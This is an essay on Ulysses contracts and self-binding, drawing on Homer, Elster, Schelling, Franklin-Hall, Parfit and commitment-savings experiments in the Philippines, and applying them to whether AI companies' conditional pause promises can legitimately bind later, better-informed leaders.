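# Ulysses contracts and the legitimacy of binding later, better-informed decision-makers

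## Ulysses, the Sirens and the promise to pause AI development

In a Ulysses contract, a person tells someone else to carry out a decision later, even if the person has changed their mind by then and objects. For example, a patient with a recurring mental illness may, while well, instruct doctors to treat the next episode even if the patient refuses treatment during it. Some political theorists think a nation binds itself in much the same way when it adopts a constitution. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have published similar promises to stop if their systems become dangerous before the protections are ready. In each case, an earlier decision-maker tries to settle what a later one may do. But the later decision-maker often knows more, and in a country or a company may be a different person, which raises the question of when it is legitimate to bind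 them.

Ulysses contracts take their name from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, which A. T. Murray translated in 1919. Ulysses is the Latin name of its hero, Odysseus, a Greek commander sailing home from the war at Troy. The goddess Circe warns him about the Sirens, who sit in a meadow beside a great heap of bones and whose singing beguiles every man who comes near. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax so that they can row past. If he wants to listen, the crew must tie him hand and foot, upright against the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go.

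Ulysses repeats the instructions to the crew. Near the island the wind drops, and he kneads the wax, stops the men's ears with it and has them tie him up. The Sirens call to him by name and offer him knowledge. They say that whoever listens goes home "a wiser man", because they know all that Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on earth. The Dickinson College Commentaries point out that bards deliver the same kind of knowledge elsewhere in the poem. Ulysses wants to hear more and orders the men to free him, signalling with his eyebrows, but Perimedes and Eurylochus get up and add more rope. When the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

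In a single speech, Circe advises Ulysses to have himself bound for the Sirens, and only for them, and to use his own judgement for the next danger. Beyond the Sirens' island the route divides, and there she declines to say fully which way he should go. She describes both routes and tells him to ponder the choice himself.

### What counts as self-binding

The social theorist Jon Elster turned the episode into a standard example in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Elster's Ulysses is less than fully rational, "being weak and knowing it", but he can achieve indirectly what a stronger man would achieve directly. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) condenses the definition. A person binds herself if her act at time 1 removes some of the options she would otherwise have had at time 2 and adds none, and if the binding is easier than doing the right thing unaided at time 2. Ulysses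 could otherwise have sailed on or made for the meadow, and the binding leaves him only the first option.

Elster's own text is fussier. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions and commitment, sets out five conditions:

- The person must act in order to make a later decision more likely. A smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident has not bound herself.
- If the act changes the later options, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one.
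- The act must start some causal process in the outside world.
- The act must meet less inner resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
- Binding must be something the person does, as opposed to something she leaves undone.

Elster's condition about options is looser than Verbeek's summary suggests. A man who has arranged to forfeit $1,000 if he smokes can still smoke, so his new options are not simply a subset of the old ones. But he can no longer smoke for free, and that seems to be enough to satisfy Elster's wording. Rothwell reads the condition more strictly, as requiring something close to irreversibility. On the broader reading, self-binding (or precommitment) means acting now to remove options one expects to want later or, as most real commitments do, to make them harder or more expensive to choose.

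A resolution differs from a Ulysses contract because nothing outside the person enforces it. Elster calls resolutions "decisions to decide" and expects little of them, since keeping one depends on the same will that is in doubt. *Ulysses’ will*, a paper on self-control, argues that using external constraints is a proper form of self-control but is not willpower.

Verbeek moves the story to a suburb, where Ulysses walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, with friends inside and Penelope waiting with dinner. He decides beforehand to wave and walk on. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Verbeek treats this decision as a plan, which makes going in unreasonable but not impossible. Plans resist reconsideration, but if Ulysses learns something he could not have known when he made the plan, he may have grounds to think again, whereas the ropes on the ship hold him whatever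 he learns.

An ordinary promise gives another person a claim, which that person can waive. Someone who has promised to help a neighbour move house is free once the neighbour no longer wants the help. In a Ulysses contract, the other party guards the promiser's own earlier decision, with instructions to ignore any attempt to withdraw it. Rothwell discusses an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which a drinker hands the car keys to a friend for the evening. Waldron doubts that this fits Elster's definition, because the arrangement relies on the friend's judgement, which the drinker does not control, rather than on a mechanism. Rothwell answers that giving up control is the whole purpose. That seems right, but Waldron also imagines that the drinker's baby falls ill during the party, when everyone else is drunk or has no licence. The drinker who then asks for the keys has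 learnt something that bears on the decision. Rothwell replies that a commitment can turn out badly and still be a commitment, which is true but does not settle whether the friend should return the keys.

### What a company promises when it promises to pause

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, builds general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. In a conditional pause commitment, a developer promises to stop training or deploying stronger models if a stated danger appears before stated safeguards are ready. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early account of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. It asked developers to set out in advance the test results that would make further progress unsafe, the protections they would then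 need, their testing procedure, their readiness to pause, and how outsiders could check. METR hoped to win over both people who think AI extremely dangerous and people who think it too early to worry, because work would stop only if the tests found a danger. It added that this depends on the tests being accurate. It also proposed an escape clause under which a developer facing reckless rivals might in some scenarios set the promise aside, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

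Suppose a fictional company, Northlight, publishes such a promise in 2026. The capability it names is guiding someone with a first degree in biology through making a dangerous virus. The safeguard is security good enough to stop criminals stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. If testers find the capability before that security is in place, Northlight has a duty to wait, which means training nothing stronger until it is. In 2028 the testers find the capability, and the security team needs eight more months, so Northlight must wait that long while its competitors carry on. The finding is the commitment's trigger, and the assessor is whoever has the authority to declare that the model has the capability.

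AI companies have made promises that resemble Ulysses contracts. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists eight of those policies as containing conditions for halting development. One of the eight was Anthropic's, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* later reported that the company had dropped its pledge.

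### Where the company stops resembling the ship

People in the AI industry also use Homer's image. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in a personal capacity, that he expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". We can take the image literally by putting Northlight's leaders of 2028 in Ulysses's place.

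Developers deciding whether to keep a promise to pause will know things they did not know when they made it. Circe had told Ulysses what he would hear, what it does to people and how to survive it, and nothing he could learn at the mast would make landing a good idea. The developers of 2023 had no such briefing. Anthropic (2026) recalls that when it wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now write and run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. It also found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because some models had clearly come close to a threshold but the company could not be sure whether they had crossed it. Anthropic gave this account while explaining why it was loosening its own commitments, so it is not a neutral source. But METR had warned in 2023 that the science of such tests was very new, which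 makes the complaint believable.

The later decision-maker may know facts that the earlier one could not have known. But the Sirens also tempted Ulysses with knowledge. A leader who says "we understand this much better now" may be reporting a discovery or giving in to temptation, and would use the same words in either case. This leaves open how much the new knowledge should count and whether anybody can tell it from a pretext.

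The leaders who have to keep Northlight's promise may also not be the ones who made it. On the ship, one man gives the order, wears the ropes and escapes death because of them. A company can replace its chief executive, its board and most of its owners within a few years, and these successors never agreed to the promise. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Perhaps a promise passes to the next holder of an office as a company's debts do, or perhaps each new leader is entitled to start afresh. Elster himself came to doubt that constitutions are self-binding, partly because they may bind others. The ropes also save Ulysses himself, whereas a pause at Northlight would mostly protect people with no connection to the company. That may give the founders more of a right to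 bind their successors, or it may just make the arrangement a poor example of self-binding.

Ulysses can be sure that his judgement will fail, because Circe tells him that the Sirens beguile all who come to them. He also knows where this will happen, and that the effect will end when the ship is out of earshot. Northlight's founders can only guess whether their successors' judgement will fail. Those successors might bend to investors and rivals, or they might think clearly and simply disagree. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark can predict that his preferences will reverse, but he has no reason to think that his judgement will be worse at sixteen, only that different things will be good for him by then. Verbeek concludes that Mark should not commit himself now to avoiding girls for ever. Similarly,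 a founder can foresee that the leaders of 2028 will not want to pause without knowing whether their judgement will be impaired, like that of Ulysses, or whether only their preferences will have changed, like Mark's.

It is also hard to say who plays the crew. In the poem they are separate from Ulysses, physically able to hold him, and unable to hear either the Sirens or him. In a company, the leader who is meant to be bound can often undo the commitment. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, lets the chief executive or a designee make all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. All twelve policies also allow for revisions, and Karnofsky stresses that Anthropic could always revise its own. A rule that its author can rewrite at will removes no options, so by Elster's standard it may be closer to a resolution than to a binding constraint,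 except for any embarrassment that comes with rewriting it in public. Directors, employees, outside auditors or a government might enforce the commitment instead. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though the developers still write the framework.

Whoever plays the crew's part will need to know what is going on, but Homer's crew know Circe's words only through Ulysses, who relays them imperfectly. Circe said he could listen if he wished, but he tells the men that she instructed him alone to listen. A little later, he doesn't tell them about Scylla, the monster Circe predicted would take six of them, because he fears they will stop rowing. An outside body enforcing a pause might well depend on the developer in the same way for most of what it knew about the models.

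Krzysztof Pelc's *Ulysses Unbound*, adapted from a lecture given at Oxford in November 2025, describes a question for graduate students: "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" The shipmates have a good deal of help. The earlier Ulysses predicted the later one and told them exactly what to do with him, they know which island they are passing, and they cannot hear him. Northlight's board in 2028 has a document signed by a chief executive who has since left, and a new chief executive, with every legal right to the job, who thinks the virus test was badly designed and has brought the data to prove it. The directors can hear the new chief executive's argument, and it is far from obvious that they should refuse to listen.

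## Which faults justify binding oneself

Whether Northlight's directors should listen to the new chief executive depends largely on why the chief executive no longer wants to pause. Only some of the reasons people go back on a decision would have justified taking the later choice away from them.

Suppose a woman books an appointment for Friday to have a tooth out and asks her husband to get her there whatever she says. On Friday she refuses to go. She may have panicked at the thought of the needle. She may be calm but mind the pain more now that it is only hours away, in which case she will gladly rebook for next week and refuse again when the day comes. Or the dentist may have rung to say that the clinic mixed up its X-rays and the tooth is healthy. Her husband does her a favour by driving her there anyway if she has panicked or is only putting off the pain, but if the dentist has rung,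 she would lose a healthy tooth.

Panic, like rage or craving, is a passion that temporarily crowds out things she would otherwise consider. Putting off the pain is an example of time inconsistency, which means preferring one course in advance and another when the moment comes, without new information. Both are distortions, predictable faults in the later decision-maker's judgement or motives, and she could plan for both when she made the booking. The phone call brings new information. If she had thought of that possibility beforehand, she would have told her husband to let her off.

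Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, gives a similar list of what people guard against by binding themselves: passion, time inconsistency and changes of preference. New information is not on it. A change of preference alone seems a much weaker reason for binding than panic or procrastination. Elster is explaining why people bind themselves, and some plainly do it because they dislike what they expect to become. Mark, the eleven-year-old who foresees that he will like girls, could bind himself for that reason, but nothing will be wrong with his judgement at sixteen, and it isn't obvious that anyone should help him bind his older self. The economist Thomas Schelling thought it a real question which of a person's rival selves an outsider should support.

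Elster adds that, besides removing options or making them harder to choose, people may delay them or keep themselves from finding out that they exist. Keeping oneself ignorant looks like binding oneself against information, and sometimes it is sensible. Seneca tells a story in which Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found folders of letters to his rival Pompey from men who had been hostile or neutral. Caesar burned them. He would have learned a good deal from the letters about whom to trust, but he gave up that knowledge to guard against the anger they would have provoked.

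People can also mistake a passion for a change of mind. Kopylov (2022) models a person who starts out confident of her goals, comes under temptation, and then begins to doubt whether the goals were right. The doubts are temporary, but while they last she may refuse a commitment that would have helped her, and later she gives in. A smoker in this state thinks that one or two cigarettes a week probably do no harm, not that he is craving one. Asking people whether they have really reconsidered is therefore not much use, because they may sincerely believe they have. A better test is whether the earlier self, shown the same fact, would have changed her mind too. The woman who booked the dentist would have cancelled on hearing about the X-rays, and her husband can ring the clinic to check. Hearing that she was going to be frightened would not have made her cancel, since she already knew that.

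### An effort that costs 6 and brings 8

Economists often model time inconsistency as present bias. In the simplest version, a person gives full weight to whatever happens now and the same reduced weight, say a half, to everything later. Suppose a task will lower her wellbeing by 6 tomorrow and raise it by 8 the day after. Today the loss and the gain both lie in the future, so both count half, and she values the task at 0.5 × (8 − 6) = +1. She plans to do it. Tomorrow the loss is immediate and counts in full, while the gain still counts half, so she values the task at 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2. She refuses, although she has learnt nothing new. If she had bound herself to do it, she would have lost 6 and gained 8.

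Suppose the cost turns out to be 10. Tomorrow she refuses again, since 0.5 × 8 − 10 = −6. But her earlier self would also have refused if she had known the cost, because 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1. An unconditional commitment would make her bear a cost of 10 for a benefit of 8.

She refuses in both cases, and someone who heard only the refusal could not tell that they differ in how much effort is required. If the benefit is 8, her earlier self wants her to act whenever the effort is below 8, but her later self will act unaided only when it is below 4. Binding is therefore unnecessary below 4, helpful between 4 and 8, and harmful above 8. The case for it depends on how likely the effort is to exceed 8, which is why economists have built models that weigh commitment against flexibility.

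A fine, unlike a rope, lets her back out if the cost rises. At a cost of 6 she needs an incentive of more than 2, so a fine of 3, paid on the spot if she refuses, is enough. If the cost jumps to 20, she pays the fine and loses 3 instead of 12. At a cost of 10, though, she does worse with the fine than with the rope, paying 3 to avoid a net loss of 2. A fine of 1 is worse than none, because she still refuses and is 1 poorer. She might easily set the fine that low if she wrongly expects to count later benefits at 0.7 tomorrow, because she would then predict a value of 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and think a fine of 1 was ample.

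Accurate self-knowledge is not enough either if a person has no way to bind herself. In *Commitment*, Collins describes someone with the same half weight on later rewards who must choose between an OK film today, worth 6, a good film next week, worth 10, and a great film in two weeks, worth 16. Today she prefers the great film, which counts 8. But she can see that next week she will choose the good film, which will then count its full 10 against 8 for the great one. That leaves the OK film at 6 and the good film at 5, so she watches the OK film now. She ends up with the worst of the three because she correctly predicts her own weakness and cannot do anything about it.

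*Ulysses' will* treats paying in advance as a common but ineffective way to commit oneself. Someone who has paid for a year at the gym has lost the money whether or not she goes tonight, so she still values tonight's visit at a net −2. The paper suggests paying in advance and getting money back only for following through. In this example, a refund of more than 2, paid on arrival, would be enough.

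### Binding oneself to move other people

The commitments discussed so far all guard against some fault in the person who makes them, but people also bind themselves when they expect no fault. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic from non-strategic self-binding. Strategic self-binding aims to change what others do. A general who burns the bridge behind his army need not doubt his own courage. He wants the enemy to see that the army cannot retreat, and to give way.

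This only works if the enemy knows about the bridge, whereas a smoker's contract with his bank can work in secret. A strategic commitment may also bind the general to something foolish. If the enemy attacks anyway, the general may well be right to want to retreat. He accepted that risk in order to make the threat, and anyone who now holds him to the commitment cannot claim to be protecting him from himself.

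A pause promise can be both kinds of commitment at once. Northlight's founders may distrust what their successors will do when a rival's product is selling well, and they may also hope that rivals will feel safer stopping if they can count on Northlight to stop. These purposes call for different terms. If the founders mainly want to influence rivals, the promise has to be public and believable. It loses much of its point if the rivals continue regardless, so an escape clause for reckless rivals, like the one METR proposed, makes sense. The same clause is dangerous if the founders mainly want to guard against commercial temptation, because a tempted leader would say "our rivals aren't stopping." Founders who never state their purpose let their successors choose whichever one suits them.

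### Commitments made in the heat

On the traditional view, which Elster's 2003 article examines, a person binds herself while calm to prevent what she would do in the grip of passion. Ulysses fits this view fairly well, because he gives his orders before he hears the Sirens. But Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the book that contains *Ulysses Revisited*, points out that people may also precommit themselves to anger to get their way. A negotiator who works himself into a rage makes it harder for himself to accept a low offer, and the other side can see that.

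Elster also warns that people may bind themselves while already in a passion. A man who is furious with his brother can give away the cottage they share and tell the whole family that he will never speak to his brother again, so that breaking his word would humiliate him. Like a smoker who hands over his savings, he has removed one option and made another harder to choose. But here the fault lies in the earlier decision, and the calm man who regrets it a month later is the better judge.

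An outsider who has to enforce a commitment therefore needs to know what state the earlier self was in and what state the later self is in now. This is hard to establish for a company. Northlight's founders might have written their promise after months of careful testing, or in the week after one frightening result. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to make a promise, as well as to break one, so they might have written it to impress recruits and regulators.

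### How well people choose their own commitments

Even a calm person with a real weakness may choose the wrong way to bind themselves. Economists have tested this by offering people actual contracts and seeing who signs and who keeps to them. Several of these experiments took place on the Philippine island of Mindanao.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank to design a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so clients got nothing extra for accepting the restriction. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28 per cent) accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. The difference was about four-fifths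 of the average client's initial savings.

Despite the average gain, half of the 202 clients who opened the account never added to the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 who had set a target sum reached it within the year. Marketers also visited a separate group of clients and urged them to save, without offering the new account. Clients offered the account gained more on average than this group, but the difference was not statistically significant, although they were somewhat more likely to have increased their savings at all.

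Still, some evidence suggests that the account met a real need. The researchers had asked clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. When 110 accounts reached their set date, the owners of 109 rolled the savings over instead of withdrawing them. The owners apparently did not come to resent the restriction, though many of those accounts presumably held very little.

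The account also had an escape clause. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. A hospital bill is evidence that the facts have changed, and a client who merely wants money for a party would struggle to produce one. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

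The same bank offered smokers a harsher contract. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes how its staff approached people smoking in the street and invited them to put money into an account for six months, typically with weekly visits from a collector. At the end, the smoker took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned his money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed. Savers may lock money away partly for a strategic reason, to keep it from a spouse or relatives, but this contract was much more clearly aimed at the smoker's own temptation.

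Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the contract signed it. By the end, the average client had deposited 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test a year after the start, when no money was at stake, smokers whom the bank had offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. This increase was more than a third of the control group's quit rate, a large effect for such a programme. But 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises such trials, adds that nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the money and how much from the collectors' visits.

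Giné and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures. The smokers may have been overconfident or only partly aware of their own inconsistency, or they may have known the odds and thought one serious attempt was worth the money, in which case losing the deposit was not a mistake. Those who failed had also deposited less. Larger stakes might have helped them quit, or people who were already likely to quit might have been willing to risk more.

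*When Commitment Fails* (John 2015) is the most direct test of whether people pick the right commitment. John surveyed 913 people in low-income areas, helped each draw up a savings plan, and gave each a free account with 100 pesos in it. John then offered half of them, chosen at random, an account with fixed regular deposits and a penalty for missing them. Clients chose the size of the penalty, which went to charity, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on the savings goal. John offered another quarter an account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and colleagues had studied.

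Twenty-seven per cent accepted the account with the penalty. Offering it raised savings by 585 pesos per person by the dates people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average. This was roughly four times the effect of offering the withdrawal account. Yet 55 per cent of those who accepted the account with the penalty defaulted and paid the penalty, which came to about a day's wage. Eighty per cent had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

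John thinks most of these clients made the same mistake as the woman with the fine of 1. They knew they had a problem but underestimated it, and chose a penalty too weak to change their behavior. In John's model, even a slight underestimate is enough to cause this, because people choose the smallest penalty they expect to work, which leaves no margin for error. The survey results are consistent with this explanation, since people who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did.

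Bad luck seems unlikely to explain why so many clients stopped saving. Nearly all of them either stopped immediately after the opening deposit or completed the plan, and misfortune would probably not strike so many in the first week or two and hardly anyone after that. This matters because someone who falls ill or loses a job has new information and may be right to stop. John finds some support for two other explanations, that clients were too optimistic about their income and that they quarrelled about money at home. The measure of self-awareness also rests on survey answers, so the diagnosis is plausible but not certain.

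People in richer countries seem to make similar mistakes. John cites research by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier on American gym members, who chose contracts that were poor value for how often they went. In an experiment that Giné and colleagues cite, 37 of 51 business students chose to set themselves binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, but the students did not always set them at the best times.

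### From savers and smokers to companies

Homer's Ulysses orders enough rope to hold him, but many of the savers and smokers chose commitments that were too weak. They misjudged themselves, mostly by expecting their later selves to need less restraint than they did. None of this evidence suggests that they were wrong to want to save or to stop smoking. Still, it does not fit well with the picture of a wise earlier self and a foolish later one, because the earlier self also judged poorly how to bind.

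Applying these results directly to AI developers would be rash. Nobody has assigned companies at random to make pause promises. The savers were binding themselves, and a smoker who has failed to quit several times knows something about how he will behave, whereas Northlight's founders would be guessing about people they may never have met. Those people will face pressure from investors and rivals rather than a craving. That pressure may be stronger or weaker than a craving, and replacing the chief executive will not remove it. On Mindanao, a bank also held the money, and the client could not rewrite the contract. The smokers' bank had a fairly clear urine test, whereas Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

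The biggest difference is in what the bound party might later learn. A smoker is unlikely to learn anything in six months that would make smoking a good idea, so the cost in the worked example stays at about 6 and the only open question is whether the commitment is strong enough to hold. An AI developer may discover that the cost is 10, or that the benefit was never 8, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about how well people write commitments when that can happen. The closest case was the savings account whose exceptions included hospital bills, but nobody used the exceptions in the period that Ashraf and colleagues report.

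Four out of five of John's clients took the smallest penalty on offer, and they had no audience to impress. This seems relevant to a company that sets its own penalty for breaking a promise. The company has an extra reason to choose a weak one, because it can earn credit for the promise as soon as it publishes it, long before anyone has to keep it. If embarrassment is the only penalty at Northlight, the founders may have made the same mistake as these savers, or they may have known that it would not bind their successors.

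## Whether the earlier will outranks the later one

Even a commitment strong enough to hold usually needs someone else to enforce it. Sooner or later the person who made the commitment tells the enforcer to stop, which conflicts with the earlier instruction. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, a pair of lectures at the University of Michigan, Schelling (1982) asked whether we must keep a promise to frustrate someone later if he then releases us from it, and whether we are even allowed to.

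Schelling imagines a patient who is allergic to anaesthetics and needs an operation. In front of witnesses, the patient signs a request that the surgeons carry on however fiercely he begs them to stop. Schelling expects them to do so, since the pain will pass and the man who signed will be back in charge and grateful.

Schelling is much less sure about a promise to let him die. He imagines asking a friend to let him die, or even to make him die, in certain gruesome circumstances that he describes in detail, and to ignore any plea to the contrary. The worst happens and he pleads to live, arguing that the self who made the request "couldn't know what I know now". Schelling doesn't say what the friend should do. The patient on the operating table could use the same argument, since he agreed to the pain before he knew what it felt like, but he will be alive afterwards to say whether the surgeons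 were right.

But Schelling came to doubt that thanks prove much. He remembered a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands exactly what is happening and begs them not to do it. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors later. Then he imagined recovering, thanking them, and hearing that the other leg needed the same treatment. He might want to take his thanks back. People who are not in pain find it easy to say that the pain is worth it. Schelling noted, "I write only when I am awake", and saw a similar bias in his own views about people who can't get out of bed.

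He concluded that both selves can be authentic, and that outsiders then have to deal fairly with both, much as they would with two people. But a surgeon with a screaming patient needs a reason to side with one self over the other, and this conclusion doesn't provide it.

### When an earlier decision still speaks for the person

Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, offers such a reason, in the form of a condition. A person has authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier instruction expresses the values that are still hers at the later time better than her later refusal does. A further article, *Remaining True to Ourselves*, in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2024), applies the same line of thought to dementia and spells out more of the reasoning. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

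1. A person's values speak for her with more authority than her urges do. Her values are her considered judgements about what is worthwhile in her own life, and she keeps them while she is asleep or thinking about something else.
2. What she says at a particular moment may express those values badly, for instance if she is ill, exhausted or distracted by pain.
3. If she changes her values, the new ones normally replace the old. Anyone who went on counting the views she had discarded would be ignoring her decision to discard them.
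4. The new values replace the old only if she is answerable for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she made it. For that, she must still be able to understand and appreciate what she used to value.
5. So her earlier instruction can outrank her later refusal only if the values behind it are still hers and the refusal expresses them less well.

Franklin-Hall defends the third step on the grounds that a person's present values count because she is the one who made up her mind. Franklin-Hall thinks it is too weak to appeal instead to people knowing more as they get older, because outsiders could then go back to her earlier values whenever they had reason to think her judgement had got worse.

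Better information still matters on this account, because it can change which decision best expresses a person's values. When the woman with the dental appointment heard that her tooth was healthy, her values didn't change, but refusing to go expressed them better than her earlier instruction to her husband did. Franklin-Hall similarly discounts value judgements based on wrong predictions.

The dementia article is about what is good for a person and deliberately leaves aside her right to run her own life, so it supports a claim about authority only indirectly. The condition is also only a minimum, since enforcing a contract that meets it could still do more harm than good.

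Mania seems to meet the condition fairly easily. Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder has signed a directive to treat her next manic episode. During the episode she refuses treatment, spends her daughter's university fund on a racehorse and says she has never thought so clearly. She still values her daughter's education and has not reconsidered how much it matters, but her refusal expresses that value badly. The directive would have a weaker claim if she had come to think, over several years and while well, that the treatment was worse for her than the episodes.

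The earlier will does not outrank a later one that comes from a sincere conversion. Suppose a convinced atheist makes her brother promise to keep her out of any convent. At forty, after years of reading and argument, she becomes a Catholic and wants to enter one. She can explain what she used to believe and why it persuaded her, so she is answerable for the change, and her brother has no authority to stop her even if he thinks she was wiser before. She would be answerable even if she had drifted into belief without much thought, as long as she could have thought about it. She would also be answerable if she found her younger self strange. Franklin-Hall describes Don, a happy husband and father who once meant to stay a bachelor all his life. The idea is now alien to him, but he can still see why it appealed.

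The brother might fairly ask whether a sect has been manipulating her. Franklin-Hall mentions freedom from manipulation as a possible further requirement but does not pursue it.

### The nobleman who expected to lose his ideals

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

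Parfit believed that a person's survival over time consists of physical and psychological connections, which can weaken by degrees. On that view, the wife might reasonably feel that the young man she made her promise to no longer exists and so cannot release her from it. Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) objects that the case is more complicated than Parfit supposed, and that the world he describes might be much harder to live in than he allowed.

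The young man did not yet own the land, so if the middle-aged man is somebody else, the young one gave away another man's inheritance. If they are the same man, he can ask why he may not change his mind like anyone else.

Under Franklin-Hall's condition, the wife would have to find out how her husband changed. If he studied land reform and decided that it would leave the peasants worse off, his present view is his own, and the document no longer represents him. But if he still thinks the peasants should have the land and simply can't bear to part with it, the document reflects his values better than his request does, and she has good reason to refuse. Both of them may find it hard to tell which has happened.

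He may also have stopped caring after twenty comfortable years. He could still explain what drew him to socialism, so he is answerable for the change and the condition favours him. This would have dismayed the young man, who feared that kind of fading. He told his wife that his ideals were essential, but this does not help his case, since that was itself an opinion he could revise. Anyone who thinks comfort can corrupt a person will find the condition too lenient here, and a company's founders might have the same fear about their successors.

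### When the person can't understand what she used to want

Dementia is a harder case, because the person may lose a value without ever reconsidering it. Franklin-Hall gives the example of Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He used to think privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life, but now he walks around the common areas half undressed, which upsets his children and doesn't bother him.

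The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have sided with the earlier Mr Amato, assuming that the later one no longer has any view of his life as a whole. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in the things that make a life genuinely better. Critical interests depend partly on a person's own convictions about how to live. When someone can no longer form such convictions, Dworkin judged their critical interests by the convictions they used to hold.

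The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that a patient's interests depend on the capacities he has now. Privacy and dignity may be very important to most competent adults, but she thinks it "nonsense" to say they affect the wellbeing of many severely impaired patients. If Mr Amato can no longer care about being seen undressed, Dresser would ask whether he is warm, safe and content.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position in between. She lets a person's present outlook decide as long as they can still care about anything in a sustained way, and turns to their former values only after that. Franklin-Hall shows that this has an odd result. Ms Bell, who has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms that she once badly wanted to keep in the family. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about the heirlooms but still cares about other things, and that by 88 she can't care about anything.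 On Jaworska's view, keeping the heirlooms in the family is not in her interests at 85 but is again at 88.

Franklin-Hall avoids this by taking each value separately. If the disease has destroyed Ms Bell's ability to understand why the heirlooms mattered, she never changed her mind about them, and keeping them in the family is still one of her interests. The joy she now takes in giving them away also counts. To weigh the two, Franklin-Hall thinks her family should ask what Ms Bell would have wanted just before the illness, if she could have watched her present self with sympathy and known that she would soon be in that position.

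The later Ms Bell knows what living with dementia is like, which the earlier one did not. Healthy people may be too gloomy or too hopeful about it. Normally a person who learned something so important could rethink her values, but the illness that gives Ms Bell this knowledge also stops her from using it to do so. Franklin-Hall's solution is to ask what the earlier Ms Bell would decide if she had the knowledge.

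That idea is attractive, but relatives cannot consult the earlier Ms Bell and have to guess what she would have said. Schelling warned that anyone close enough to be trusted with such a decision probably has a stake in it. Some people with dementia also reject the emphasis on the past. Christine Bryden, who has lived with the condition for many years, writes that she finds meaning in the present. Franklin-Hall replies that many people with a diagnosis can still change their minds in the full sense, and that a person's interest in something does not automatically justify forcing it on them. Franklin-Hall's article concentrates on everyday matters such as clothes and heirlooms, and doesn't settle whether doctors should obey an old instruction to withhold antibiotics from a patient who now seems to be enjoying life.

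### The case for letting people change their minds

Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, is more suspicious of earlier decisions in general. People change their minds because they are still thinking, and since they begin with limited knowledge, they ought to keep revising their commitments. Bagchi calls the capacity to do this persistent agency and thinks it is as much a part of being an agent as the power to make promises. Even someone who seems to break a promise out of weakness may be returning to reasons she had earlier judged less important.

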